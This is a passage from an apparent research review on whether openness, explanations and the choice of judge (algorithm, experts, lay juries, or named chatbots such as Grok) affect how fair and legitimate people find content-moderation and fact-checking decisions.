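| Participant failed | +0.16 | −0.32 |

Publishing how the algorithm worked made people judge a biased algorithm significantly more harshly. Its effect on people who had failed, relative to those who had passed, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. So there is no sign here that openness reconciles people to failing, and some evidence that it strengthens their objections when the system has a visible flaw. That may be the right reaction, because people who inspect a biased system should think less of it.

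Who built the algorithm mattered more than whether its workings were published. Unequal error rates lowered an algorithm's perceived fairness by about a point if an outside company had built it, but hardly at all if the organization's own computer scientists had. Participants may have assumed that insiders made honest mistakes. Insiders might get less benefit of the doubt on a platform whose owner one party distrusts.

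Wang and colleagues tested only the effect of announcing openness, since participants never saw the published material. Participants who read that the organization published nothing still saw its error rates, so a stronger contrast might have produced a larger effect. Even so, the announcement is probably all that most users of a large platform would ever learn about its published code.

### Four ways to explain a refusal

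If reasons matter more than code, the kind of reason might matter too. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested four kinds in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, using stories about fictional people whom a computer had turned down for a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, bumped from an overbooked flight, or locked out of a bank account. One of them, Sarah, drives 800 miles a month, a fifth of it at night, and doesn't qualify for the cheapest insurance.

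The insurer could list each factor with its weight in the decision, or state how much a factor would have to change to alter the result. A *case-based* explanation describes a similar customer, here Claire, who had an accident within the following year. A demographic explanation gives statistics about people of the same age, gender or occupation.

The researchers first interviewed 19 people in a British city as they worked through such cases. Many objected to judging anyone by other people's records. They liked explanations that showed what the person could do differently, such as asking for a smaller loan. One worried that people who knew how the algorithm worked would learn to game it. Another found the questions about fairness hard to answer, saying that a computer just does what it is told.

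Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments in which British participants rated their agreement with statements about each decision on a five-point scale. In one, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, across a dozen cases. Style rarely made a significant difference. The exceptions were ratings of the process in loan cases and of whether the system had considered appropriate factors, where the test statistics imply that style accounted for about 3% and 6% of the variation, respectively. In the other experiment, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four companies, each using a different style of explanation. Style had a more consistent effect here, accounting for about 8% of the variation in ratings of the process for loans and 5% for insurance, and case-based explanations did worst.

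The experiments are little help in choosing a style of explanation for moderation notices, because people notice style mainly when they can compare several. A platform's users normally see the same style repeatedly, and Binns and colleagues suspect that this repetition makes people focus on the facts of the case and ignore how it is explained.

In preliminary tests, Binns and colleagues found that participants tended to treat questions about fairness as asking whether they agreed with the decision, so the researchers asked about agreement first to separate the two. Many fairness ratings in this literature may therefore partly measure agreement with the outcome. In the main results, finding the process fair correlated at 0.40 with understanding how the decision came about and at 0.69 with thinking that the person deserved the outcome.

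The 2021 review by Starke and colleagues drew on more than 25,000 observations, and its findings on transparency are also mixed. A 2018 study by A. J. Wang, a different researcher, found that transparency increased perceived fairness, but the 2020 experiment with Mechanical Turk workers found that it didn't. One study of news recommendations found that explanations made the system seem fairer. Some comparisons found that algorithms seemed fairer than human decision-makers, and others found the opposite. The review's one fairly consistent result is that people think better of an algorithm that favors them.

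Later work has refined these findings without overturning them. The German experiment and the 2025 replication both support giving reasons, and the survey in three countries found a reliable but modest gain. A field study of investment advice was less encouraging. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) found that phone users were more likely than desktop users to accept a recommended portfolio, and new customers more likely than returning ones, with or without the fuller explanation. They call explanations "not a universal lever for adherence".

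### When openness costs trust

People disappointed by a decision want an explanation most, and may also be the most easily put off by a bad one. In René Kizilcec's 2016 experiment *How Much Information?*, students received grades from a peer-assessment system. Those whose grade was lower than they had expected trusted the system less, unless it explained how it had arrived at the grade. When it gave still more detail, their trust fell again. Henning and Langenbach cite the study as evidence that explanations can be too numerous, too long or too complicated, and Wang and colleagues cite similar findings to argue that too much detail confuses people.

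Their German experiment doesn't contradict this, because its best letters were only a few sentences long. If Kizilcec's result holds for moderation, a platform that attaches the technical record to a short reason could lose the benefit of giving that reason. It could still put the record on a separate page for the few who want it.

Perceived fairness depends on what people learn as well as how much they read. In a 2019 study that Starke and colleagues describe, explaining an algorithm for dividing resources made it seem fairer when the explanation helped people see that everyone had benefited equally, and less fair when it helped them see that the division was uneven. Publishing a log of moderation verdicts could likewise lower perceived fairness if more of them went against one party, even if every verdict was accurate.

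Simply disclosing that AI was used can also reduce trust. In thirteen experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that participants consistently trusted people and organizations less when they disclosed using AI. These included supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. Changing the wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The effect was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or considered AI accurate.

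Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to lower perceived legitimacy. They use the word as institutional theory does, to mean something closer to whether conduct seems proper than to whether a body has the right to decide. A professor who uses AI to grade essays may seem to be neglecting a duty, although nobody doubts the professor's right to grade.

Their findings don't favor secrecy, because the penalty was larger when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. A platform that relies on classifiers will eventually have to admit it or be found out, so it can realistically choose only between a smaller penalty now and a larger one later. The experiments compared people who disclosed AI use with people who said nothing, whereas an AI adjudicator that everybody already knows to be an AI has less to disclose. Still, the penalty persisted in experiments where participants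 knew about the AI beforehand.

### Trust without a good reason

Openness can also raise trust without anyone checking whether that trust is deserved. For example, the German letters included an assurance that the office had followed the applicable regulations. Applicants learn nothing from this, since any office is supposed to follow them. The assurance still raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions by 0.30 points, about a quarter of the gain from a full explanation. Henning and Langenbach compare it to the "placebic" justifications that psychologists have studied since the 1970s, which have the form of a reason but no content.

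A similar effect occurs with human institutions. In *Transparency actually*, a 1,099-person experiment published online in 2013, de Fine Licht found that people who thought a political decision process was transparent rated it as much fairer and were more willing to accept the decision. But their impression of transparency depended mostly on cues, such as what outside sources said about the process, and much less on how open the process really was. Actual transparency had no direct effect on whether they accepted the decision.

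Wang and colleagues' announcement was also a cue, but it failed. This may be because the Mechanical Turk workers read only a description of what the organization itself did, whereas an outside source that vouches for an institution's openness has some independence. The stakes may also have mattered, since the workers had just learned whether they had won or lost something they wanted. A company can't count on a press release about open code to have the effect that de Fine Licht's cues had.

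An unearned gain in trust may look like a success to an operator that wants acceptance, but it is worse for users, who need to notice when the system is wrong. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, tested ways to explain AI's role in credit decisions to consumers. Its researchers found that consumers may welcome more information about how an algorithm works, but that the information can make them worse at challenging errors. They stress that the effect depends on the context and on the design of the explanation.

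The same could happen with the post about ballots from dead voters. If the label came with three paragraphs on the classifier's training data and accuracy, the user might be impressed and never notice that the classifier had misread the spreadsheet.

### From visa offices to disputes about truth

Very little of this evidence involves a dispute about facts, and the differences between these cases and factual disputes mostly make openness less promising for an AI adjudicator. The reasons that worked best in Germany relied on facts that the applicant had no cause to doubt, such as the daycare letter's statement that the centers the mother had chosen had no places left. The label on the ballot post would say that the voters died after mailing their ballots. The Republican neighbor disputes that claim, and it comes from a county clerk whom the neighbor may not trust. Such a reason can still persuade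 people who had not heard the explanation, but it does much less for someone who has heard it and thinks it's a lie.

Reasons that tell people what to change have the same problem. The user could learn that the platform would have left the post alone if the post had mentioned when the voters died. That advice is practical, like telling a loan applicant to ask for less money, but following it means conceding the disputed point.

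A 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, summarized in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that Americans judged algorithms and human managers about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling work, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating employees because they believed algorithms lack intuition. Checking a date of death against a voter file looks mechanical, but deciding whether a true statement misleads looks much more like evaluation. Publishing the code for that decision would confirm that a program is doing something many people think it can't do well.

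The authorities in these studies also had the advantage that hardly anyone denies a state's right to decide who gets a visa or a daycare place. An office that explains itself therefore needs only to show that it used its power properly, while a platform that labels political claims must also justify having that power. The studies seldom measured whether people accepted an authority's right to decide. Grimmelikhuijsen asked about trustworthiness, Wang and colleagues and the German researchers asked about fairness, and the survey in three countries covered delegation in general. No study tested whether people shown a verdict they believed to be false still thought the system had the right to give it.

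The main experiments on openness did not compare supporters of different parties, although research on what goes into an algorithm suggests that they would react differently. In two studies that Starke and colleagues review, liberals and conservatives saw the same information about the same system, but conservatives considered it fairer to use sensitive facts such as race and gender. When a fact widened the disparity in outcomes, liberals' fairness ratings dropped much further than conservatives' did. If a platform published the list of facts its classifier considers, some readers on each side might find a new reason to distrust it, possibly for different reasons.

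## Whom do people want deciding what is misleading: experts, crowds or algorithms?

When Americans rate possible judges of online content, they rank experts first. In the largest survey, they rated an algorithm only slightly above a coin flip. In an earlier experiment, more participants called an algorithm impartial than said so of any other judge, but they gave experts more authority. None of these studies measured how people would rate an algorithm they could inspect.

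### Impartial, but not the preferred judge

Pan and colleagues recruited American Facebook users on Mechanical Turk for a 2022 experiment and kept 93 valid responses. They used nine real posts involving incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation that had split an earlier group of users over whether Facebook should take them down. Each participant saw four decisions, and the researchers chose at random whether Facebook had supposedly removed the post or left it up. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented.

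Each decision came with a short description of who had made it. Facebook engineers had built the algorithm and trained it on examples of posts that broke the site's rules. The paid contractor had studied similar examples in a workshop. The jury consisted of six randomly selected users with some training, and the expert panel of six specialists in content moderation, human rights and digital rights. The jury and the panel had each deliberated by video and reached a unanimous decision.

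The legitimacy score was the sum of five answers and could range from 5 to 25. Experts scored 1.81 points above the algorithm and 1.68 above the jury. The jury deliberated just as the experts did, so deliberation can't explain the experts' lead.

At the end, participants compared all four judges directly. Some named more than one, so the columns can add up to more than 100%.

| Judge | Most impartial | Least impartial | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy |
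|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 51% | 13% | 30% | 34% |
| Expert panel | 28% | 8% | 41% | 9% |
| Jury of users | 18% | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Paid contractor | 9% | 46% | 14% | 35% |

The reasons people gave explain how the algorithm could lead on impartiality but trail on legitimacy. Of the 46 people who called it the most impartial, 24 said it has no beliefs or agenda, and 17 said it follows logic, data or rules. Of the 30 who called it the least trustworthy, 15 said it lacks human understanding, and 12 said it performs badly. These opinions are compatible, since the Republican neighbor could believe both that a classifier treats the parties alike and that it doesn't understand what a spreadsheet of dead voters means.

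The score also limits how much impartiality can count, because only one of its five questions is about fairness and impartiality, and that question can change the total by at most 4 of the 20 points.

Even among the people who trusted the algorithm most, a quarter said their trust depended on whether its makers had built it fairly, and a few wanted checks on its decisions or the chance to appeal to a person.

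Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered far more than who made it. The researchers measured on a five-point scale how well each decision matched the participant's own view of what should happen to the post. Each step toward agreement added 1.87 points to the legitimacy score, about as much as replacing the algorithm with experts. Moving from one end of the scale to the other added roughly four times as much, but few people move that far on a given post, so the single step may be the more useful comparison.

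Agreeing with the outcome affected ratings of all four judges about equally. Experts started with higher ratings, but theirs fell as much as the algorithm's when people disliked the outcome. With 93 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between judges, and it was too small to compare the parties reliably.

### Ratings from people who imagine losing

Martel and colleagues had a much larger sample. They used the polling company YouGov to survey 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023, with quotas to match the national population. Each respondent rated 20 decision-makers that would judge whether content on a platform such as Facebook deserved the label "harmfully misleading". They rated each one on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, while imagining that they disagreed with its verdict.

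The table gives the ratings for the most basic version of each, with three members on every jury or panel, no discussion, and no knowledge test for laypeople.

| Decision-maker | Perceived legitimacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Domain experts, such as health professionals for medical claims | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.61 |
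| Nationally representative jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The algorithm scored 1.20 points below domain experts. The coin flip, though as impartial as a judge can be, came last, at 1.39 points below them. People evidently want a judge that can tell a misleading post from an accurate one, and they have little confidence that the algorithm can.

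The head of the company did no better than the coin, which fits wider opinion of the industry. In *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*, a Pew Research Center report, St. Aubin (2026) found that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much power in politics. Some of that suspicion may extend to the algorithm, since on a real platform the company owns it. In the 2022 experiment, 16% of participants raised the concern that a platform could program its own biases into an algorithm.

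The gap between experts and the algorithm is about 20% of the available range here, compared with 9% in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. People may judge an algorithm more harshly when they imagine that it has ruled against them, but this is a guess, because the two surveys also differed in their samples and descriptions.

### How a lay jury catches up

Respondents found lay juries more acceptable when the juries had 30 members rather than three, when members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and, for the most part, when members discussed the content. Increasing the size from 30 to 3,000 did not make juries more acceptable.

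The gains were largely additive. A nationally representative 30-member jury with a test and discussion scored 4.21, and a politically balanced one scored 4.15, about the same as domain experts who judged independently. Discussion also raised the experts' rating by 0.16 points. But when respondents had to choose between two decision-makers, they chose the best lay juries 67% or 68% of the time and the best expert panel 66% of the time.

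These results give more reason to think that procedure can increase acceptance than the Swedish experiments did, where most refinements of a procedure had no effect. The design may explain some of the difference, because people may notice the details of a jury mainly when they can compare several, as with the explanation styles that Binns and colleagues tested. Respondents also only imagined losing and never saw a verdict on an actual post.

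### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, and the difference was larger for fact-checkers than for domain experts. Still, Republicans rated both groups above any basic lay jury. Martel and colleagues therefore question whether Meta's decision to drop fact-checkers reflects what even its right-leaning users want.

When each type of judge had every advantage, Republicans preferred lay juries to experts who discussed the content, and Democrats preferred the experts. Independents rated them about equally, at 4.01 for the juries and 3.98 for the experts.

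Republicans do not seem to object to expertise itself. They gave higher ratings to juries drawn from the nation or from the platform's users when jurors had to pass the knowledge test, though the requirement did not clearly raise their ratings of politically balanced juries. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans distrust particular groups of experts because of who those experts are, perhaps suspecting them of political bias.

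The parties hardly differed in their views of the algorithm, the company head and the coin flip. An AI judge in a politically divided public therefore starts without the partisan gap that fact-checkers face, but only because both sides think poorly of it.

### Labels that persuade

A platform can also use an algorithm to warn readers and leave the judgment to them. In *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy of Hyper-partisan Misinformation*, Jia, Boltz and colleagues (2022) tested how well such warnings persuade. In an experiment that began in March 2021, 1,677 American liberals and conservatives used a website that looked like Twitter. They read 12 posts about COVID-19, half of them false, which appeared to come from either conservative or liberal candidates for Congress. Some participants saw no labels. The others saw a label on each false post saying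 that an algorithm, other users or third-party fact-checkers disputed its accuracy.

The hardest test was whether conservatives would doubt false posts from conservative candidates. Without a label, they rated the accuracy of these posts at 3.93 out of 7. The algorithm's label lowered that rating by 0.49 and the fact-checkers' label by 0.37, but the difference between the two labels was not statistically significant. The label from other users lowered it by only 0.18, which could be chance. All three labels lowered liberals' ratings of false posts from their own side, by between 0.51 and 0.60.

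Conservatives also rated the algorithm's label as more objective and less politically biased than the fact-checkers'. Liberals considered fact-checkers less biased when the false posts came from conservatives, and the algorithm less biased when the posts came from liberals.

This result can be reconciled with the 2023 survey, where the algorithm did far worse than fact-checkers. Jia and colleagues measured persuasion, and a reader can take a machine's warning into account without wanting the machine in charge. Their algorithm also had better credentials, since readers who moved the cursor over the label were told that the platform had developed it with fact-checkers and that it detected misinformation "quickly and accurately".

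Martel and colleagues similarly suggest, as a remedy, that a platform could give its algorithm some of the legitimacy of experts or well-qualified lay panels by training it on their decisions. The conservatives' response to the algorithm in 2021 is consistent with that idea but doesn't test it, because no group saw the algorithm without its credentials.

Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic Interventions Matter*, asked 1,003 American adults in March 2022 how effective they thought different labels were. Respondents rated labels from third-party fact-checkers as more effective than those from algorithms or other users, although in the earlier experiment the algorithm's label had lowered belief in false posts about as much as the fact-checkers' label.

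### Saying that the moderator is an AI

*Shall AI moderators be made visible* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a platform reveals that an AI did the moderating. According to Cornell University's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, nearly 400 people believed they were testing a new site for sharing pictures of food. Bots played the other users. Over two days, participants came across a moderated comment from one bot to another, which was either plainly harassing or ambiguous. The site attributed the moderation to an AI, to other users or to nobody in particular.

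When the comment was plainly harassing, participants trusted all three moderators about equally. When it was ambiguous, they were more likely to doubt the AI's decision and to question whether the system was accountable, meaning whether it acted in the interest of all users. They doubted an unidentified moderator less than one they knew to be an AI.

The ballot post is an ambiguous case, since the dispute is about what it leaves out. If people react to misinformation as they did to harassment, naming the AI would reduce trust in a platform most on the posts that people argue about most. Schilke and Reimann found a similar loss of trust in people who disclose that they use AI. However, the participants in the Cornell experiment were bystanders, and harassment depends more on tone than on fact.

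### Nobody opened the algorithm

Martel and colleagues varied the size, qualifications and discussions of their lay juries, but described the algorithm only as "Computer algorithm", with "NA" for everything else. Respondents were not told who had built it, how accurate it was or whether anyone could inspect it. The 1.20-point gap therefore measures what people think of an algorithm they know nothing about, and doesn't show whether an open algorithm would do better.

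The other experiments don't fill the gap. Pan and colleagues gave every participant the same description of the algorithm and kept all four of their descriptions short, partly to imitate how opaque moderation is in practice. Jia and colleagues also used a single description. Ozanne and colleagues varied only whether users knew that the moderator was an AI, which is about the least an operator can disclose.

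Two other studies varied how open the system was. In a 2019 experiment that Jia and colleagues describe, Seo and co-authors added an explanation of how the algorithm worked to a machine-learning warning on news stories. With that version, participants were best at recognizing both false and true stories, but their trust in the warnings stayed low. In 2022, Molina and Sundar tested "interactive transparency," a form of openness that also lets users give the system their own input. Molina told Penn State that it may help people understand AI as well as trust it.

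The comments that Pan and colleagues collected suggest which objections openness might answer. Only five participants said that they didn't understand one of the processes well enough. One of them distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't tell how its makers had built it or what it looked for. Publishing the code and rules might reassure that person, and perhaps those whose trust depended on the algorithm being built fairly. Far more people brought up performance. A quarter of all participants commented, in effect, that an algorithm can't follow the nuance and context of human language, and publishing the code doesn't improve that. Publishing error rates might help if they were low.

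### Opinion since 2023

The 2023 survey is old for a study of attitudes to AI, because systems have improved greatly since. Respondents who read "computer algorithm" may have pictured something much cruder than a current chatbot. People may also react differently to a chatbot they know by name or to an AI-written note on X.

Newer polls still show little trust in AI as a judge of truth. In Verasight's *Trust in AI to fight online misinformation remains low*, a survey of 1,000 American adults in November 2025, 67% had little or no trust in AI to identify misinformation and prevent its spread, and 28% had some or a great deal. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), conducted in June, 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information. That question combines accuracy with bias, so it can't show whether AI has lost its reputation for impartiality.

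In the most recent poll, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), interviewers asked 1,036 adults in July and August how likely they would be to consider information factual under each of 12 conditions. Forty-nine percent were extremely or very likely to do so if scientists had verified it, compared with 17% if the media had, 11% if most people thought it was true, and 9% if an AI bot or agent had verified it, the lowest share for any condition.

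The share of Americans with little or no confidence that information from AI is reliable and factual fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to AP-NORC. Most of the shift was to being "somewhat" confident, and only 9% are very or extremely confident. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, from March 2026, about 24% of adults said they use chatbots to fact-check things they come across.

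All these polls measure trust or use, not whether people think an AI has the right to decide what others see, and they don't compare open and closed systems. AP-NORC found that 71% of adults consider it extremely or very important that a source explain how it gathered its information. But that finding is about sources in general, and people who want an explanation won't necessarily accept a verdict because of it.

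## Do partisans accept fact-checks written by AI?

Partisans usually shift their beliefs toward an AI's verdict on a claim, even when the claim suits their own side. They shift less when they think the AI favors the other party. None of the main experiments measured whether people accept an AI's right to settle the matter, but some recorded which AI people chose to consult. That choice matters because people who check a claim on X ask a bot with a name, an owner and a reputation, while pollsters ask about "AI" in general.

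### Two bots on one platform

X users can request fact-checks by tagging Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, or the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analyzed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events. According to the news site Indicator, "is this true?" was the most common message sent to Grok in its first six months on X.

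People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. On posts that both bots had rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time and contradicted each other 13.6% of the time, with one calling a claim true and the other calling it false. The remaining third fell somewhere in between. So if a Republican asked Grok about a post and a Democrat asked Perplexity about the same one, there would be roughly a one in seven chance that they got opposite verdicts.

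Renault and colleagues found that professional fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's replies on X matched their ratings 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. The versions of Grok available through its API, which programmers use to connect it to other software, matched their ratings about as often as the fact-checkers matched one another. Testing only the API would therefore have overestimated how often the Grok that X's users consult agrees with fact-checkers.

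Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that the bots also rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. Cameron Martel, who led the survey on the legitimacy of moderators, told Glauser that AI is useful against well-known myths but struggles with breaking news. A dispute over ballots a week after an election is closer to breaking news than to a well-known myth.

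Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of laypeople show the same pattern. Because both bots produce it, one company's politics is a less likely explanation, although the two models could share a bias from similar training data.

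For most users, the bot works more like an adviser than a judge. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from the spring of 2025. They found that 76.8% of users had asked it only once, and that its answers rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked. But four in five requests were replies in an existing thread, so users were often asking about a post by someone else, who hadn't chosen Grok as the judge. Neither study measured how people react when a stranger asks a bot to rule on their post.

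### What a name does to a verdict

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The bots' fact-checks shifted participants' beliefs toward accuracy by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok. This partisan difference did not appear with Perplexity.

The split looks like a reaction to Grok's reputation, and probably to Musk's. It can't be a reaction to AI as such, since Perplexity is an AI too. The researchers produced it just by disclosing which model had written the text, which is about the most basic form of transparency. Participants didn't inspect the instructions that xAI publishes for Grok, so the experiment can't show whether more openness would have narrowed the gap.

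Blind comparisons suggest that Grok's reputation had little to do with its answers at the time. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 unnamed models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, and both parties rated xAI's models the second most slanted (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025).

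Hall repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025 and reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that people rated Grok's answers the most left-leaning of all. In the same months, Republicans on X were choosing Grok as their fact-checker. The two findings differ somewhat in subject, since Hall's team asked about questions of value, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, while X's users mostly wanted facts. Even so, it seems unlikely that Republicans picked Grok because they had studied its answers.

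When they didn't know whose answers they were reading, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed to have no slant, even where a slanted answer could have flattered their party. Telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less biased, particularly to Republicans.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of their own models' political bias, and Anthropic released its testing code for others to use. But each company used its own model to do the grading. Based on his team's work, Hall thinks the public is unlikely to trust such grades, and he writes that self-grading "fails the legitimacy test". The team found that models' ratings of bias often differ from people's, but it didn't measure how the public reacts to companies' self-assessments, so his claim about trust is a prediction.

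Reputations can also change quickly. In a poll Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a gap of 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. If reputation followed content, Republicans should have liked OpenAI least, given how its models fared in the blind comparisons. Axios links the wider shift to the change of administration and President Trump's embrace of AI.

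By the autumn of 2026, Grok's reputation may have matched its answers better. The research group Convovo asked two models which candidate to vote for in American elections and told them not to hedge. IBTimes UK reported the result for one model in *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The other, from OpenAI, picked Democrats in 97%. According to a Taiwanese report, 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the test covered 479 races with three attempts at each, and the percentages leave out 375 refusals by Grok and 313 by OpenAI's model. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 races. The ordinary chat apps also refused the question. The test therefore shows how the models behave when programmers press them for an answer, and is little evidence of how they check facts. But headlines like IBTimes UK's could still affect how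 people read Grok's next verdict on a ballot.

### Hearing that the bot is on the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how much a partisan reputation reduces an LLM's ability to persuade. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six economic claims that most academic economists reject, for example that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant discussed one of these claims for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be persuasive and not to invent evidence.

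Before the conversation, they randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

- no message;
- a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party;
- the same warning, plus facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the other party.

The statements about Altman were all true. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and given $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. So an owner with a mixed political record can look like an opponent to either side, depending on which facts people hear.

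Participants rated their agreement with the false claim from 0 to 4, before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by 1.20 points with no warning, by 0.93 after a warning that the training data leaned the other way, and by 0.86 when the warning also covered Altman's politics. The warnings therefore cut persuasion by 23% and 28%, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the reduction came from the claim about the training data.

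The general warning that the AI might be biased made almost no difference, which suggests that operators can admit possible bias without losing much persuasive power. They lose some when people learn, or think they learn, which side the bias favors. Much of what an operator could publish, such as training data or a log of verdicts, might reveal which side that is.

Transcripts show that people who had read the strongest warning wrote and argued more rather than tuning out. The effect was about the same for both parties and for strong and weak partisans, and it didn't depend on how much people had trusted AI beforehand.

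The strongest version of the warning reduced persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations, general trust in chatbots by 0.10, and support for politicians using AI to gather information about policy by 0.24. The last measure was the most closely related to what role people think AI should have in decisions. Still, ChatGPT kept more than 70% of its persuasive effect even among people who had just read that it was against them.

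### A bot that shows its leaning

A bot's political leaning can matter much less when people see it in the bot's sources. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. The left-leaning bot could search only outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one only outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers also instructed each bot to express its side's principles. Participants saw a list of example outlets, and colored badges in the answers marked each source as left or right.

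In the first experiment, 412 Americans used both bots, in random order. In the second, 293 people chose one bot. Everyone rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a bot, and rated it again. The bots began every answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
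|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People followed bots from the other side almost as readily as bots from their own. The one exception was in the first experiment, where a bot that seemed politically distant raised people's trust in true headlines favoring the other party less than a bot that seemed moderate. If we picked one person at random from each group, the moderate bot would have the larger effect 27 percentage points more often than the distant one. For false headlines, the bot's perceived leaning made no significant difference.

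This result seems to conflict with the 28% loss DiGiuseppe and Robison found, but the studies differ in several ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the bot's training data was skewed against them, while He and colleagues only showed which outlets each bot used. Both of He and colleagues' bots also had to cite sites such as Snopes where possible, so the right-leaning bot's verdicts often drew on the same human fact-checkers as the other bot's. And people who rate a headline, read a verdict and rate the headline again a few minutes later may partly be giving the answer they think the researchers want.

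A bot's political leaning mattered far more when people chose which bot to use. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives and only about a quarter of moderates picked the right-leaning one. So openness about a bot's sources didn't stop it from persuading people on the other side, but it helped them avoid the bot when they had a choice.

### Wrong and unsure verdicts

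The table also shows that wrong verdicts persuaded people, so persuasion doesn't prove that a bot is accurate. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when a bot correctly called one true. People resisted errors somewhat better on false headlines, but the errors still moved their trust in the wrong direction.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that found the same weakness in a much worse fact-checker, ChatGPT 3.5. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, and others saw fact-checks by humans. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed only 3, called 4 false and gave no definite verdict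 on 13.

The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's had no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because readers took the lack of a rebuttal as a mild endorsement.

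Accuracy has improved since then. The bots that He and colleagues tested in 2026 correctly identified 80% to 91% of true headlines, compared with 15% for ChatGPT 3.5. Wrong verdicts still did harm in their experiments. An "unverifiable" verdict no longer did harm on false headlines, because it lowered trust in them. On true headlines, the same verdict lowered trust in one experiment and raised it in the other.

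Raz holds that an authority is justified if deferring to it serves people better than judging alone. ChatGPT 3.5 failed this test, and the 2026 bots probably pass it. Both influenced people, so people's willingness to follow a bot's verdict is weak evidence that the bot deserves to be followed.

### Persuaded by a judge they distrust

A change in belief is also weak evidence that people accept the judge, because a fact-check can change the minds of people who distrust the fact-checker. The clearest evidence for this comes from labels by human fact-checkers. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 Americans judged true and false news posts, either without warning labels or with labels on most of the false ones. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker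 Labels Work* (2024), labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

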